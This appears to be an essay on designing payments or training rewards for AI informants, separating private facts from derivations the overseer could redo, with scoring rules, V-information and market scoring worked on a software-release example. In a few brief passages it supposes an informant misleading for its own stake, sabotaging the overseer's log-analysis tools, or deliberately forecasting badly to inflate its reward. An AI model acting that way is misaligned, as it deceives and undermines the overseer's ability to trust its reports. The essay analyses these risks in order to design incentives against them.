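# Paying AI systems for information the overseer lacks, not for computation it could redo

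## What an overseer pays for when it pays an AI system

People who ask an AI system a question often reward it for the answer. This payment may be money or training reward, the number that a training process uses to make a behaviour more or less likely. The overseer is the person or already trusted model that asks the question, receives the report and sets the payment. The informant is the AI system that reports. A human expert can also be an informant, and economists wrote much of the theory with human experts in mind.

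A useful report may contain facts the overseer had no access to, conclusions it could have drawn from material it already had, or both. Either kind of content improves the overseer's decision, so a payment that depends only on the improvement treats them alike. There are good reasons to treat them differently, and one decent reason not to.

### A release that may crash

A company is about to ship a new version of its software, and the overseer has to say how likely the release is to crash. It starts at 50%. It also holds a pile of logs from earlier runs that nobody has read, and an analysis of them would move its forecast to 70%. The informant has analysed the same logs. It has also run a private test, on a customer's machines whose configuration the overseer has never seen. A bad result in that test moves the forecast to 90%, a good one to 30%. (Someone who has read the logs and is waiting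 for the result should expect the two figures to average out at 70%, which makes the bad result twice as likely as the good one.)

The public inputs are everything the overseer has access to when it asks the question, whether or not anyone else has it. In this example, they are the logs, the source code and whatever else is on its servers. The test result is private information, a fact that no amount of computation on the public inputs would yield. The step from 50% to 70% is a redoable derivation, a conclusion the overseer could draw from the public inputs within its own budget of time, money and computing power. If the release goes out in ten minutes and the log analysis takes a day, the same step is an out-of-budget derivation, which follows from the public inputs but exceeds the overseer's budget. A bigger budget would make it redoable again.

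The test is an experiment because the customer's configuration is unknown. If the informant had run the program on a standard machine, with code and inputs that the overseer also holds, the test would have been a computation, even if it looked like an experiment, and the overseer could have derived the result itself.

Work on reasoning under limited resources makes the same distinction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an observer who knows a computer's program but not its output. The output may depend on a coin toss the observer missed, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which the observer has not had time to work out. The observer could settle the question about the digit, but not the coin toss, by thinking harder. *CaRT* (2025), which is about teaching language-model agents when to stop gathering information, similarly distinguishes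 "explicit" information seeking, which draws on an outside source, from "implicit" information seeking, which draws on the model's own reasoning. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), an economic model of delegation to an AI agent, treats the agent's ability to carry out tasks as separate from its ability to obtain information, and the overseer may not know either.

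### Paying for an honest forecast

Before considering where a forecast came from, the overseer needs a payment rule that gives the informant no incentive to misreport it. The standard choice is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. An informant that forecasts a 90% chance of a crash scores ln 0.9, about −0.11, if the release crashes, and ln 0.1, about −2.30, if it does not. The scores are never positive, but the overseer can add a constant without changing anyone's incentives. A forecast of 0% for something that happens scores minus infinity, so in practice the overseer needs to set a minimum probability that an informant may state.

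Suppose the informant believes that the chance of a crash is 70%. If it reports a probability q, it expects to score

0.7 · ln q + 0.3 · ln(1 − q).

At q = 70% this comes to −0.611. Exaggerating to 90% lowers it to −0.765, and hedging to 50% lowers it to −0.693. In general, with belief p, the slope of the expected score is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition in 1956. They write the log score with a minus sign, as a penalty to minimise. Both conventions are common, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

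The argument assumes that the informant cares only about its expected score. An informant that also has a stake in the release going ahead might give a misleading forecast even if that worsens its score.

The log score also rewards accuracy regardless of where it comes from. An informant that reads the logs, runs no test and reports 70% will on average score higher than a forecast of 50%. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, measure the incentive to gather costly information as the expected score with the information minus the expected score of the prior forecast. In the release case the prior could be 50% or 70%, and the payment depends on which one the overseer uses.

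### What a report adds to the public inputs

Information theory has a quantity for this difference. The mutual information between two variables X and Y measures how far knowing one changes the odds on the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ Pr[x, y] · log( Pr[x, y] / (Pr[x] · Pr[y]) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero when the variables are independent. Let X be the informant's report and Y whether the release crashes. The overseer wants to know how much X tells about Y once someone already knows a third variable Z, the public inputs. That is the conditional mutual information, which Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, write as

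I(X; Y | Z) = Σ Pr[x, y, z] · log( Pr[x, y | z] / (Pr[x | z] · Pr[y | z]) ).

The fraction inside the logarithm equals Pr[y | x, z] / Pr[y | z], which is the probability of the actual outcome given the report and the public inputs, divided by its probability given the public inputs alone. So the conditional mutual information is the average gain in log score from giving the report to a forecaster who has already made full use of Z. If the report contains only an analysis of the logs, Z completely determines X, so the fraction is always 1 and the gain is zero, but the gain from the test result is positive.

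Conditioning on what the overseer already knows can also raise the value of a report. Suppose that in a different release one of two modules is faulty, each customer runs one of the two, and the software crashes if the customer runs the faulty one. The overseer's logs show which module is faulty, and the informant knows which one the customer runs. If each module is equally likely to be faulty and equally likely to be the one the customer runs, either fact alone leaves the chance of a crash at 50%, but the two together determine whether the software crashes. An overseer that valued the informant's fact without considering its own logs would therefore pay nothing for it.

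The data-processing inequality puts a limit on what analysis can contribute. If someone computes a new variable M(X) from X, with no other access to Y, then

I(M(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

The data processing inequality holds for any procedure, deterministic or random. A summary of the logs, or a month of statistical work on them, cannot carry more Shannon information about the crash than the logs themselves do. Kong and Schoenebeck apply the inequality to the informant. An informant that distorts what it knows before reporting it is processing data, so distortion never raises a payment equal to mutual information. The only manipulation that doesn't lower the payment is a consistent relabelling, such as always saying "crash" for "no crash". They admit to some "wishful thinking" here, because computing the payment requires the full joint distribution of everyone's information. A real overseer sees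 only individual reports, so working schemes have to estimate the payment.

### Why a real overseer still learns from derivations

This measure assigns zero value to the log analysis, even though reading it moves the overseer's forecast by twenty points. The formula conditions on Z as though the overseer had already drawn every conclusion that Z supports. An ideal Bayesian, a reasoner that follows the laws of probability exactly, has by definition already drawn them.

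Garrabrant and colleagues show how strong that assumption is. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and a statement can never be less probable than one that implies it. The ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without having computed anything. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) refers to this as the problem of logical omniscience. No person or machine meets this standard, and an overseer with unread logs falls far short of it.

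*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where classical information theory conflicts with ordinary experience. The game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games and no human data, so by Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing. The clearest case is the pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a few random bits into a long string. The string contains only as much Shannon information as the starting bits. But to an observer who lacks those bits and has a realistic amount of computing time, the whole string looks random, and each new bit gives them new information. How much information an object holds thus depends on how much computing the observer can do, and Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes this into account.

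To an overseer with ten minutes left, a derivation that would take longer than that can be worth as much as a private fact of the same size. The data-processing inequality is no reason to refuse to pay for the derivation, but it does show that the payment is for computation, which has a different price from access to information the overseer lacks.

### Reasons for separate payments

Easy derivations can crowd out fact-finding when both earn the same price. If reading the logs earns most of the available payment with little effort, an informant may skip the test. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) works through a case with the same structure, in which graders assess essays and each earns the mutual information between their own observations and another grader's. A grader can check an essay's length, then its writing, then its quality, and can stop after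 any step. Good essays are usually well written, so length and writing, which are easy to check, already predict most of what the other grader will report. A grader who stops at the writing earns 0.9190, while one who also judges quality earns 0.9305. For the most efficient graders, earning the extra 1% takes two and a half times the effort.

With separate payment for what the other grader's quality signal adds once length and writing are known, the careful grader earns 0.0115 on that component, 2.8 times the 0.0041 that the less careful grader earns. But these amounts are tiny, so to cover the careful graders' effort Kong and Schoenebeck have to multiply the quality component by about 424, compared with 0.56 for writing. They chose the probabilities for illustration, so the example shows that crowding out can happen but gives little evidence of how large it usually is.

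Current AI systems provide some evidence. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) examined how well language-model agents understand their environments, and found that exploration limited them more than memory retrieval did. Developers typically optimise such agents to finish a task in as few interactions as possible, and the agents often fail to uncover details needed for a fuller understanding. The paper attributes this to weak incentives to explore. The parallel is loose because these agents were rewarded for completing tasks, not for reporting information, but the result is what one would expect when agents get no separate reward for finding facts.

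Computation also differs from information in how an overseer can check it. An overseer that doubts a derivation has the inputs and can redo the work, or a sample of it. Sometimes it can check a derivation that it could never have found. For example, Finzi and colleagues note that modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but that cryptographers believe are hard to reverse. An overseer that cannot find the input behind a given output can still confirm a proposed input by running the function on it.

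An overseer often cannot spot-check a private fact. *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (2018) gives the example of a firm that asks a neighbour what the firm's oil field is worth, because the neighbour's own drills reveal something about it. The firm cannot verify the answer and has nobody else to ask, so it cannot make the payment depend directly on the answer's accuracy. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes the same problem with AI agents, which pick up information that is hard for the overseer to observe and may not pass it on. In the release case, the overseer will learn whether the software crashed, but a single crash after a forecast of 90% is poor evidence that the informant ran any test. So while a scheme for derivations can rely on spot checks, a scheme for private facts has to set payments so that the informant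 earns more by being honest.

An overseer that pays one rate for any change in its estimate will pay for information it already has. Suppose an AI system moves the estimate from 50% to 90%, partly by citing the overseer's own logs and partly by reporting a new test result. If the overseer rewards the whole move, it pays for the logs as well as the test, and it pays more the less of its own material it has read. When the payment is training reward, this teaches the model that restating the files is as good as finding something out.

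### The case for one payment

However, the overseer's own computation also costs something. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* makes the general point that an agent has to decide based on the information it has and the cost of further reasoning. If the log analysis would take an engineer a day and the informant a few cents' worth of computing, the overseer should be willing to buy it. Under a rule that pays only for private information, the overseer would have to do the analysis itself or go without.

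Separating the payments also creates work for the overseer. To exclude the log analysis from the payment, it needs a baseline, which is the forecast it makes from the public inputs alone and records before reading the report. In the release case, that means reaching 70% unaided, which is work it might have hoped to hand over. For a low-stakes question, it may be sensible to pay one price and accept the waste. Two payments make the most sense when the private facts are hard to gather and the derivations are easy for both sides, or when the same scheme will run many thousands of times, as it does in training. Real reports will mix private facts with derivations anyway, since the informant may well have chosen its test because of something in the logs.

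*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) divides methods for pricing information by whether the truth will eventually be known. If it will, scoring rules and prediction markets can set the price. If not, the price has to come from buyers in an information market or from human evaluators, whom proposals such as debate between AI systems are meant to help. Peer prediction also doesn't require the truth to be known, since it pays for a report according to how it relates to other informants' reports.

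## Working out what the overseer could have found alone

To pay only for what a report adds, the overseer has to estimate what it would have concluded without the report. Conditional mutual information measures what the report adds for an overseer that has already drawn every conclusion its public inputs support, but no real overseer has done that. A realistic estimate has to come from a forecaster with a stated amount of time, computing power and skill.

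### Information for a limited forecaster

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with the set of predictors a forecaster is able to use, which they call V. It might contain every linear model, or every program that finishes within ten minutes. Each predictor f takes an input x and returns a probability f[x](y) for each possible outcome y. The forecaster's remaining uncertainty about the outcome Y is the lowest average log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) that any predictor in V can reach:

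H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ].

The V-information that X holds about Y is the fall in this loss when X becomes available:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ stands for no input. If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality can fail. For example, decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, but a program that reads ordinary language can predict much more from the decrypted text. For that program, decryption has created information.

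For payment, the overseer needs a version that takes account of what it already holds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed one to study what language models represent internally. With public inputs Z and report R, it is

I_V(R → Y | Z) = H_V(Y | Z) − H_V(Y | Z, R).

The public inputs appear in both terms so that a report isn't penalised for leaving out things the overseer already has. Comparing a forecast from the report alone with one from the public inputs alone would penalise it. For example, a report that gives only the private test result might predict crashes worse than the logs do, yet still improve a forecast when combined with them. When Hewitt and colleagues measured how much information about parts of speech one layer of the language model ELMo adds to plain word embeddings, comparing the layer alone with the embeddings alone gave 0.16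 bits, while including the embeddings in both terms gave 0.20.

This measure assigns zero value to a derivation the overseer could redo. Suppose the report R is a derivation, so that R = g(Z) for some computation g. If the budget covers both computing g(Z) and using the result, then for every predictor that reads R, V contains an equally good one that computes R from Z. So R cannot lower the best loss. R cannot raise the best loss either, because Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore an input. If computing g(Z) exceeds the budget, V may not contain those equally good predictors, and the derivation can have a positive value.

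In the release example, an overseer with time to read the logs forecasts 70% and expects a log loss of 0.611 nats. Learning the test result lowers this to 0.420 on average, so the test is worth 0.191. An overseer with only ten minutes forecasts 50% and expects a loss of 0.693. The informant's log analysis is worth 0.082 to this overseer but nothing to the first, who can do the analysis alone.

These are averages, and as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, the value for a single case can be negative, meaning the predictor would have done better without the input. For example, a report that raises the forecast probability of a crash from 70% to 90% scores −1.10 if the release then runs without crashing.

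Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, applied the single-case version to written explanations. One of their questions asks where to keep mushrooms fresh, and the answer is the refrigerator. An empty explanation b just combines the two into a sentence. They trained one model, g′, to predict the answer y from b alone, and another, g, to predict it from b together with the real explanation r. The explanation's score is

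−log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y).

Empty explanations correctly scored low, though they scored high on two older metrics based on prediction accuracy. But an explanation can earn a positive score by supporting a wrong answer, so an overseer that pays by this formula has to use the actual outcome as y, not the answer the informant proposed.

V-information also makes sense only across many similar questions. For a single question with a fixed answer, V will usually contain a predictor that happens to state that answer, so no report could improve on it. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from estimating V-information on a sample. With 10,000 cases, no forecast below 1% and 90% confidence, the sampling part of the bound is 0.23 nats, which is more than the whole value of the test, and a further term grows with the complexity of V. Actual errors will usually be smaller than the bound,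 but an overseer should not expect to measure the value of a report from a few outcomes.

### The key to an encrypted file

Suppose the overseer holds an encrypted one-megabyte file, which is eight million bits, and the informant reports the 128-bit key. The file is a well-compressed archive, so its contents look random even after decryption.

In Shannon's sense, the key carries at most 128 bits of information about the file, because learning a string can lower entropy by at most the string's length. Krenn, Pietrzak and colleagues (2016) call this a chain rule in *A counterexample to the chain rule for conditional HILL entropy*. An overseer with unlimited computing power could decrypt the file with each of the 2^128 possible keys, and would then only need the informant to say which result was right.

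A realistic overseer can run the decryption program but cannot try 2^128 keys. If the cipher is secure, the overseer can learn almost nothing about the contents from the encrypted file, and its loss in predicting them is about eight million bits. With the key, the loss falls to zero, so the key is worth about eight million bits to this overseer, 62,500 times Shannon's limit. Krenn and colleagues show that the chain rule can fail for limited observers by constructing a counterexample for one measure of how random data looks to them.

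An overseer that could not run the decryption program would gain nothing from the key. So as the overseer's computing power grows, the key's value rises from zero to eight million bits, then falls to at most 128. Hewitt and colleagues prove that adding predictors to V never raises the best loss, but the value of a report is the difference between two losses, and that difference can rise or fall. Assuming that the overseer has more computing power than it really does is therefore not always cautious.

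If the file's original contents look random, the key is private information. If the file is ordinary English, the key is an out-of-budget derivation, because almost certainly only one key produces readable text, and an overseer with unlimited computing power could find it from the encrypted file alone. A realistic overseer needs the informant's help in both cases. If the overseer already has the key and the informant sends the decrypted text, that text is a redoable derivation and is worth nothing, however long it is.

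### Information created by computation

Finzi and colleagues separate what a limited observer can learn from what still looks random to it. They consider programs P that assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[ log 1/P(X) ],

the length of the program in bits plus the average number of bits needed to describe the data with its help. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the structure that the observer can extract. The second term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, the part the observer cannot predict. For a pseudorandom generator's output of n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is nearly n for any observer restricted to polynomial time, while the epiplexity stays close to a small constant.

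Finzi and colleagues also measured both quantities for derivations, using elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from the starting row. The starting row determines the final one, so the final row adds no information in Shannon's sense. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict it. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the final row was noise to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more compute, and the measured epiplexity was high.

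So computation alone can give a limited observer new information, but how much depends on the observer's tools. A short program can do the 48 steps in 3,072 cell updates, so an overseer that can run code could easily redo even the rule 30 derivation. Another experiment used rule 54 to compare models that predicted the final row directly with models that worked through the intermediate rows. Direct prediction did better with little compute. Beyond a threshold, the step-by-step models suddenly overtook it and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because those models had learned the simple rule itself.

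Neither quantity measures how much an overseer should pay. Time-bounded entropy is high for pseudorandom strings, so paying for it would reward noise. Epiplexity leaves out the noise, but it would also miss most of the value of the private test, because a single unpredictable result adds almost nothing to the length of the best program. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity does not depend on whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. Epiplexity is also awkward to use as a training reward, because estimating it means training models. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither of the two available estimation methods naturally gives a signal for each batch of training data that takes little compute.

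*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) gets closer to a payment rule by counting only structure that helps predict a chosen target, beyond what a benchmark provides and within a stated budget. In this theory, the value of data also depends heavily on what is public. An investor can learn a lot from simulated market data, but much of that value can disappear once the investor has the simulator's code.

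Finzi and colleagues criticize V-information for limiting the time it takes to use a predictor but not the time it takes to find one. An overseer with ten minutes could therefore get credit for a crash model that runs in a second but takes weeks to train. The baseline would then be too strong, and the informant would earn too little. Finzi and colleagues count training and use against the same limit, and an overseer setting a baseline should do the same.

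### Recording the baseline

In practice, the overseer replaces the best possible predictor with a solver, a particular model or person that answers from the public inputs alone. The overseer first saves a dated copy of everything the solver may consult, including the question, the logs and the code. If the solver can search the web, the copy should include the search results, or the search tool should block pages published after that date.

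Then the overseer chooses the solver and its budget of money, time, computing power and tools. The budget should match what the overseer would actually spend on the question if it had no informant. If nobody would spend a day reading the logs, 50% is the correct baseline for the release, even though a better forecast is possible.

The overseer runs the solver several times, because both language models and people give varying answers. Suppose the logs support a forecast of 70%, but half the runs return 50% and half return 90%. A single run then has an expected log score of −0.729, while the average forecast of 70% scores −0.611. An overseer that used a single run as its baseline would pay an informant 0.118 nats just for being less erratic. It should decide how to combine the runs before seeing them, and record the combined forecast before opening the report. The recorded forecast can also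 serve as a market's opening forecast. For labels, a language model's own labels can serve the same purpose. To measure what the report adds, the overseer gives the same solver the report along with the frozen inputs.

Telling a solver that has already read the report to ignore it is unlikely to work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to forecast 477 questions and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Some of the outcomes were probably in the models' training data, and others came too late to be. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two groups. Later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose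 data did not. On questions too recent for either model, the two did about equally well.

The problem was hard to detect from the models' written reasoning. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the reasoning didn't mention later facts, yet these models showed a larger gap than the others. The knowledge in this study came from training, and a model might find a report in its prompt easier or harder to set aside. Still, the overseer should keep the report from the solver rather than rely on instructions to ignore it or on reading the solver's reasoning.

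Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, train a search agent to find documents for a separate language model, which writes the answers and does not change during training. The agent's reward is the accuracy of those answers minus the accuracy the same model reaches with three documents from a single search on the original question. Jiang and colleagues computed this baseline accuracy in advance and dropped the questions that the baseline already got right, which cut the pool from 169,615 questions to 70,286.

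This saves effort, but it makes the baseline zero on every remaining question, so training never penalises the agent for spoiling an answer that was already right. The agent also searches the same documents as the baseline. If the overseer can search them too, the documents are public inputs, and the agent is rewarded for better searching, not for access to private information. Allowing the baseline ten searches would reduce the agent's reward.

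When reports arrive one after another, the overseer has to update the baseline after each one. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) reward a search agent for evidence it has not already found. The reward for each search is the rise in coverage above the highest level reached so far, so finding the same passage again earns nothing. Adding this reward to the one for the final answer raised a small model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 51.25 to 54.34. But coverage starts at zero for every question, even when the model already knows some of the facts. An overseer would want to start from its recorded baseline, then add each report to the public inputs before pricing the next.

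### Choosing the solver

A copy of the informant's own model is the best solver for isolating private information. It gets the same public inputs and budget, but no access to the private source. Whatever the model remembers from training or can work out is available with and without the source, so any systematic difference in the forecasts should come from the source. The copy has to stay fixed during training, because otherwise the model can increase its reward by forecasting badly when it lacks the source. An untrusted model might do this even without further training.

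Using a weaker trusted model as the baseline avoids that problem, but more of the report then counts as new. The informant gets credit for private facts, for facts that only the larger model remembers, and for derivations that the weaker model cannot manage. This is the right baseline if the weaker model is all the overseer has. If the overseer also has engineers who would have read the logs, the overseer ends up paying the informant for work the engineers could have done.

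Having a person answer the question with a search engine and a code interpreter is closer to what many overseers would do without an informant. But people are slow and expensive, and they differ in skill. An overseer with thousands of questions could have people answer a random sample and use the results to check whether its model baseline is too weak.

| Baseline solver | Private test result | Fact held only in the informant's weights | Log analysis |
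|---|---|---|---|
| Informant's own model, without the private source | New | Not new | Not new, given the same budget |
| Weaker trusted model | New | New | New if beyond its ability or budget |
| Person with tools | New | New | New if it takes longer than the time allowed |

The second column covers knowledge that is in none of the public input documents and that neither the weaker model nor the person could find elsewhere. Whether such a fact is private depends on who can use the model. If the overseer can run its own copy, the weights are among its public inputs, and asking the copy is a derivation it could redo. If only the informant has access to the weights, the fact is private to the overseer. Much of what a model has memorized is also published somewhere, and a person who can look it up in time should not count it as new.

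The choice of solver can make a large difference. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a small Qwen model without documents answered 55.1% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, while Claude 3 Haiku answered 76.5%. For at least 21 of every 100 questions, an overseer that used the Qwen model as its baseline would treat the answer as new even though Haiku could have given it from memory.

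### What a wrong baseline costs

Suppose the overseer could have read the logs within its budget but records a probability of 50% anyway. A report containing the log analysis and the test result then earns 0.273 nats on average, and 30% of that is for information the overseer could have read in its own logs. An informant that only summarises the logs earns 0.082 nats, so it will skip the test if the extra 0.191 is not enough to justify running it.

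If the baseline has seen the report, the overseer makes the opposite error and pays the informant too little. The overseer might run its solver a day late, when the test result is already in a shared folder. If the test went badly, the solver also forecasts 90%, and the informant earns nothing for a fact that nobody else had. Over many questions, the informant learns that private tests earn it nothing.

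The overseer can see how much the choice of budget matters by recording two baselines, one with the smallest budget it might spend and one with the largest. In the release case these would be 50% and 70%. The overseer can then pay one rate for the step between them, which is a derivation, and another for what the test adds. The derivation is simpler to price when its answer is hard to find but easy to check. If the two baselines nearly agree, the exact budget matters little, but if they are far apart, much of the payment depends on it, and the overseer should settle the budget before the informant starts work.

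## Scoring a forecast against the overseer's own when the outcome will be known

An overseer that has recorded its own forecast and will later learn the outcome can pay an informant for improving on that forecast. It scores both forecasts against the outcome and pays the difference between the scores. The economist Robin Hanson designed this rule for prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but it also works with a single informant.

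### The logarithmic market scoring rule

In an ordinary betting market, nobody can bet until someone else takes the other side, which is a problem when only one person knows anything about the question. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed market scoring rules for such thin markets. A sponsor, here the overseer, opens the market with its own forecast. Anyone may then replace the current forecast, receiving the score of the new forecast and paying the score of the old one.

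Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, argues for a logarithmic version. If outcome i happens, a forecast r scores

s_i(r) = a_i + b · log r_i,

where r_i is the probability the forecast gave to i, b is a positive number that the sponsor chooses, and the a_i are constants. The forecaster who makes the t-th change therefore receives

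s_i(r_t) − s_i(r_{t−1}) = b · log( r_{t,i} / r_{t−1,i} ).

The constants cancel, and so do most of the scores when the sponsor adds up everything it has paid:

[s_i(r_1) − s_i(r_0)] + [s_i(r_2) − s_i(r_1)] + … + [s_i(r_T) − s_i(r_{T−1})] = s_i(r_T) − s_i(r_0).

The total depends only on the opening forecast r_0 and the last one, however many people traded in between. Since no probability exceeds 1, the sponsor loses at most b · log(1/r_{0,i}).

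Hanson shows that a market's sponsor minimises its expected payments by opening the market at its own beliefs. If the release market opens at 50%, the overseer pays at most 1 bit times b. (A bit is the unit for logarithms to base 2 and equals 0.693 nats.) If it opens at a 70% chance of a crash and that probability is right, even an informant who knows the outcome for certain earns only 0.881 bits times b on average. But the maximum payment rises to 1.737 bits times b, which the overseer would owe for a perfectly informed report of "no crash". An overseer with a fixed budget should set b so that the budget covers this maximum.

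An informant that reports once does best to report honestly. The old forecast's score is subtracted from that of the new one, but the informant can't change the old score, and the log score is strictly proper. If it has nothing to add, it can repeat the opening forecast and receive exactly zero. With several informants, or one that can report twice, an informant may gain by waiting, and the order of reports starts to matter.

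Suppose the overseer opens at Pr[y | z], its forecast from the public inputs z, and an informant that knows x reports Pr[y | x, z]. If the outcome is y, the payment is b · log( Pr[y | x, z] / Pr[y | z] ), which over many questions averages b times the conditional mutual information,

b · I(X; Y | Z),

and with logarithms to base 2, b is the price of one bit. The essay *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* derives the version without public inputs and concludes that b should reflect how important the question is. It also suggests lowering b once key information becomes public. An overseer that updates its opening forecast already avoids paying for that information, so it needs to lower b only if the remaining bits have become less useful.

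The average comes out this way only if the informant combines its fact with the public inputs, so the overseer should show it the opening forecast. If that forecast is 70% and the informant knows that a bad test result multiplies the odds of a crash by about 3.9, it can report 90% after one without ever having read the logs.

### The release example in bits

The informant in the release example has read the logs and run the test, which gives a bad result two times in three. With b set to 1, its payments are as follows.

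| Test result and report | Outcome | How often | Payment if opened at 50% | Payment if opened at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, reports 90% | Crash | 60.0% | +0.848 | +0.363 |
| Bad, reports 90% | No crash | 6.7% | −2.322 | −1.585 |
| Good, reports 30% | Crash | 10.0% | −0.737 | −1.222 |
| Good, reports 30% | No crash | 23.3% | +0.485 | +1.222 |
| Average | | | +0.394 | +0.275 |

The difference of 0.119 bits is the reward for the log analysis. If the overseer starts at 70%, it has in effect made the first trade, from 50% to 70%, itself, so a report that only repeats the analysis earns nothing, whatever the outcome.

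An informant has no reason to invent a test result, because it expects to lose money by doing so. If the opening forecast is 70%, an informant that skips the test expects to lose 0.222 bits by reporting 90% and 0.489 bits by reporting 30%.

Individual payments are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.82 bits around the average of 0.275. The average payment to an honest informant would be two standard errors above zero after about 35 releases.

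### When the overseer misreads its logs

So far the overseer's 70% has been correct. Suppose instead that it makes a mistake in its analysis and opens at 40%. An informant that runs no test, but reads the logs correctly and reports 70%, now earns

0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.6) = 0.265 bits

on average, almost as much as the test is worth. An informant that does both earns 0.540. In general, the average payment is the conditional mutual information plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the opening forecast from the correct one, which is the expected log score that the overseer's mistake costs it.

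The overseer benefits from this payment, since it would otherwise have acted on a bad forecast. But it is paying the price it set for private facts to get a conclusion it could have derived itself. An informant may also find it easier to look for the overseer's mistakes than to run tests, and one that maintains the overseer's log-analysis tools would profit from making them worse.

Past outcomes reveal some of these errors. If releases that the overseer opens at 40% crash 70% of the time, it can correct its future forecasts and work out how much it has been paying for corrections. This check misses the error when the overseer opens every release at 50% but the logs support 70% for half of them and 30% for the rest. Its forecasts match the overall crash rate, but anyone who reads the logs can still earn 0.119 bits per release.

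### Paying enough for the test

Suppose the test costs the informant c to run. It adds 0.275 bits, so the informant will run it only if 0.275b is at least c, or b is at least 3.64c. The overseer's opening forecast doesn't affect this minimum. If the overseer opens at 50%, an informant that has already read the logs earns 0.119b without the test and 0.394b with it, which is still a difference of 0.275b. At the lowest b that works, opening at 70% instead of 50% lowers the overseer's average payment from 1.43c to c.

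However, this price assumes the informant can pay when it loses. One time in fifteen, the test result is bad but the release runs without crashing, and the informant owes 5.8c on top of the cost of the test. This is no obstacle when the payment is training reward, which can be negative, but people and companies often refuse such terms. Economists call a rule that never takes money from the informant a limited-liability contract. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, found the cheapest such contract that still gets the informant to acquire its information.

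The contract is a choice of bets, one for each outcome. With opening forecast p₀, a bet on outcome ω pays α/p₀(ω) if ω happens and nothing otherwise, where

α = c / ( E[ max over ω of p(ω)/p₀(ω) ] − 1 )

and the average runs over the forecasts p that the informant might hold after its research. In the release case the largest ratio is 0.9/0.7 after a bad test and 0.7/0.3 after a good one. These average 1.635, so α is 1.575c. The informant can choose a bet that pays 2.25c if the release crashes or one that pays 5.25c if it doesn't. Without the test, either bet is worth 1.575c on average. With the test, the informant can pick the better bet each time and expects 2.575c, which leaves the same 1.575c after costs, so a slightly larger payment makes running the test the better choice.

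The overseer thus pays over two and a half times what the test costs, and an informant that guesses also gets paid. A bad baseline makes this much more expensive. If the overseer started with a forecast of 50% and offered two equal bets, an informant that had read the logs would win 70% of the time by betting on a crash without running the test. Each bet would have to pay 7.5c to make the test worthwhile, and the average payment would rise to 6.25c.

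Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, start from a cap on each payment and look for the rule that gives the strongest incentive to do research. With two outcomes, the best rule is V-shaped, meaning that the informant's expected payment is lowest when its belief equals the opening forecast μ and rises in a straight line on either side. With a cap of 1, research that leads to forecasts r earns an extra

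E[ max(r − μ, 0) ] / max(μ, 1 − μ).

For the release this is 0.190, so the informant will run a test that costs up to 19% of the cap. The rule is the same pair of bets as before, rescaled. Under a quadratic score, one minus the squared error, the informant would run the test only if it cost at most 8% of the cap. Li and colleagues show that the quadratic rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best one when the research seldom changes the forecast much.

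A V-shaped rule pays the same for every report on one side of the opening forecast, so an informant that believes 95% has no reason to say 95% rather than 75%. This hardly matters for a test with two possible results. In other cases, the overseer can mix in a small amount of a strictly proper rule, such as the quadratic score, which makes honest reporting the informant's best choice while barely weakening the incentive.

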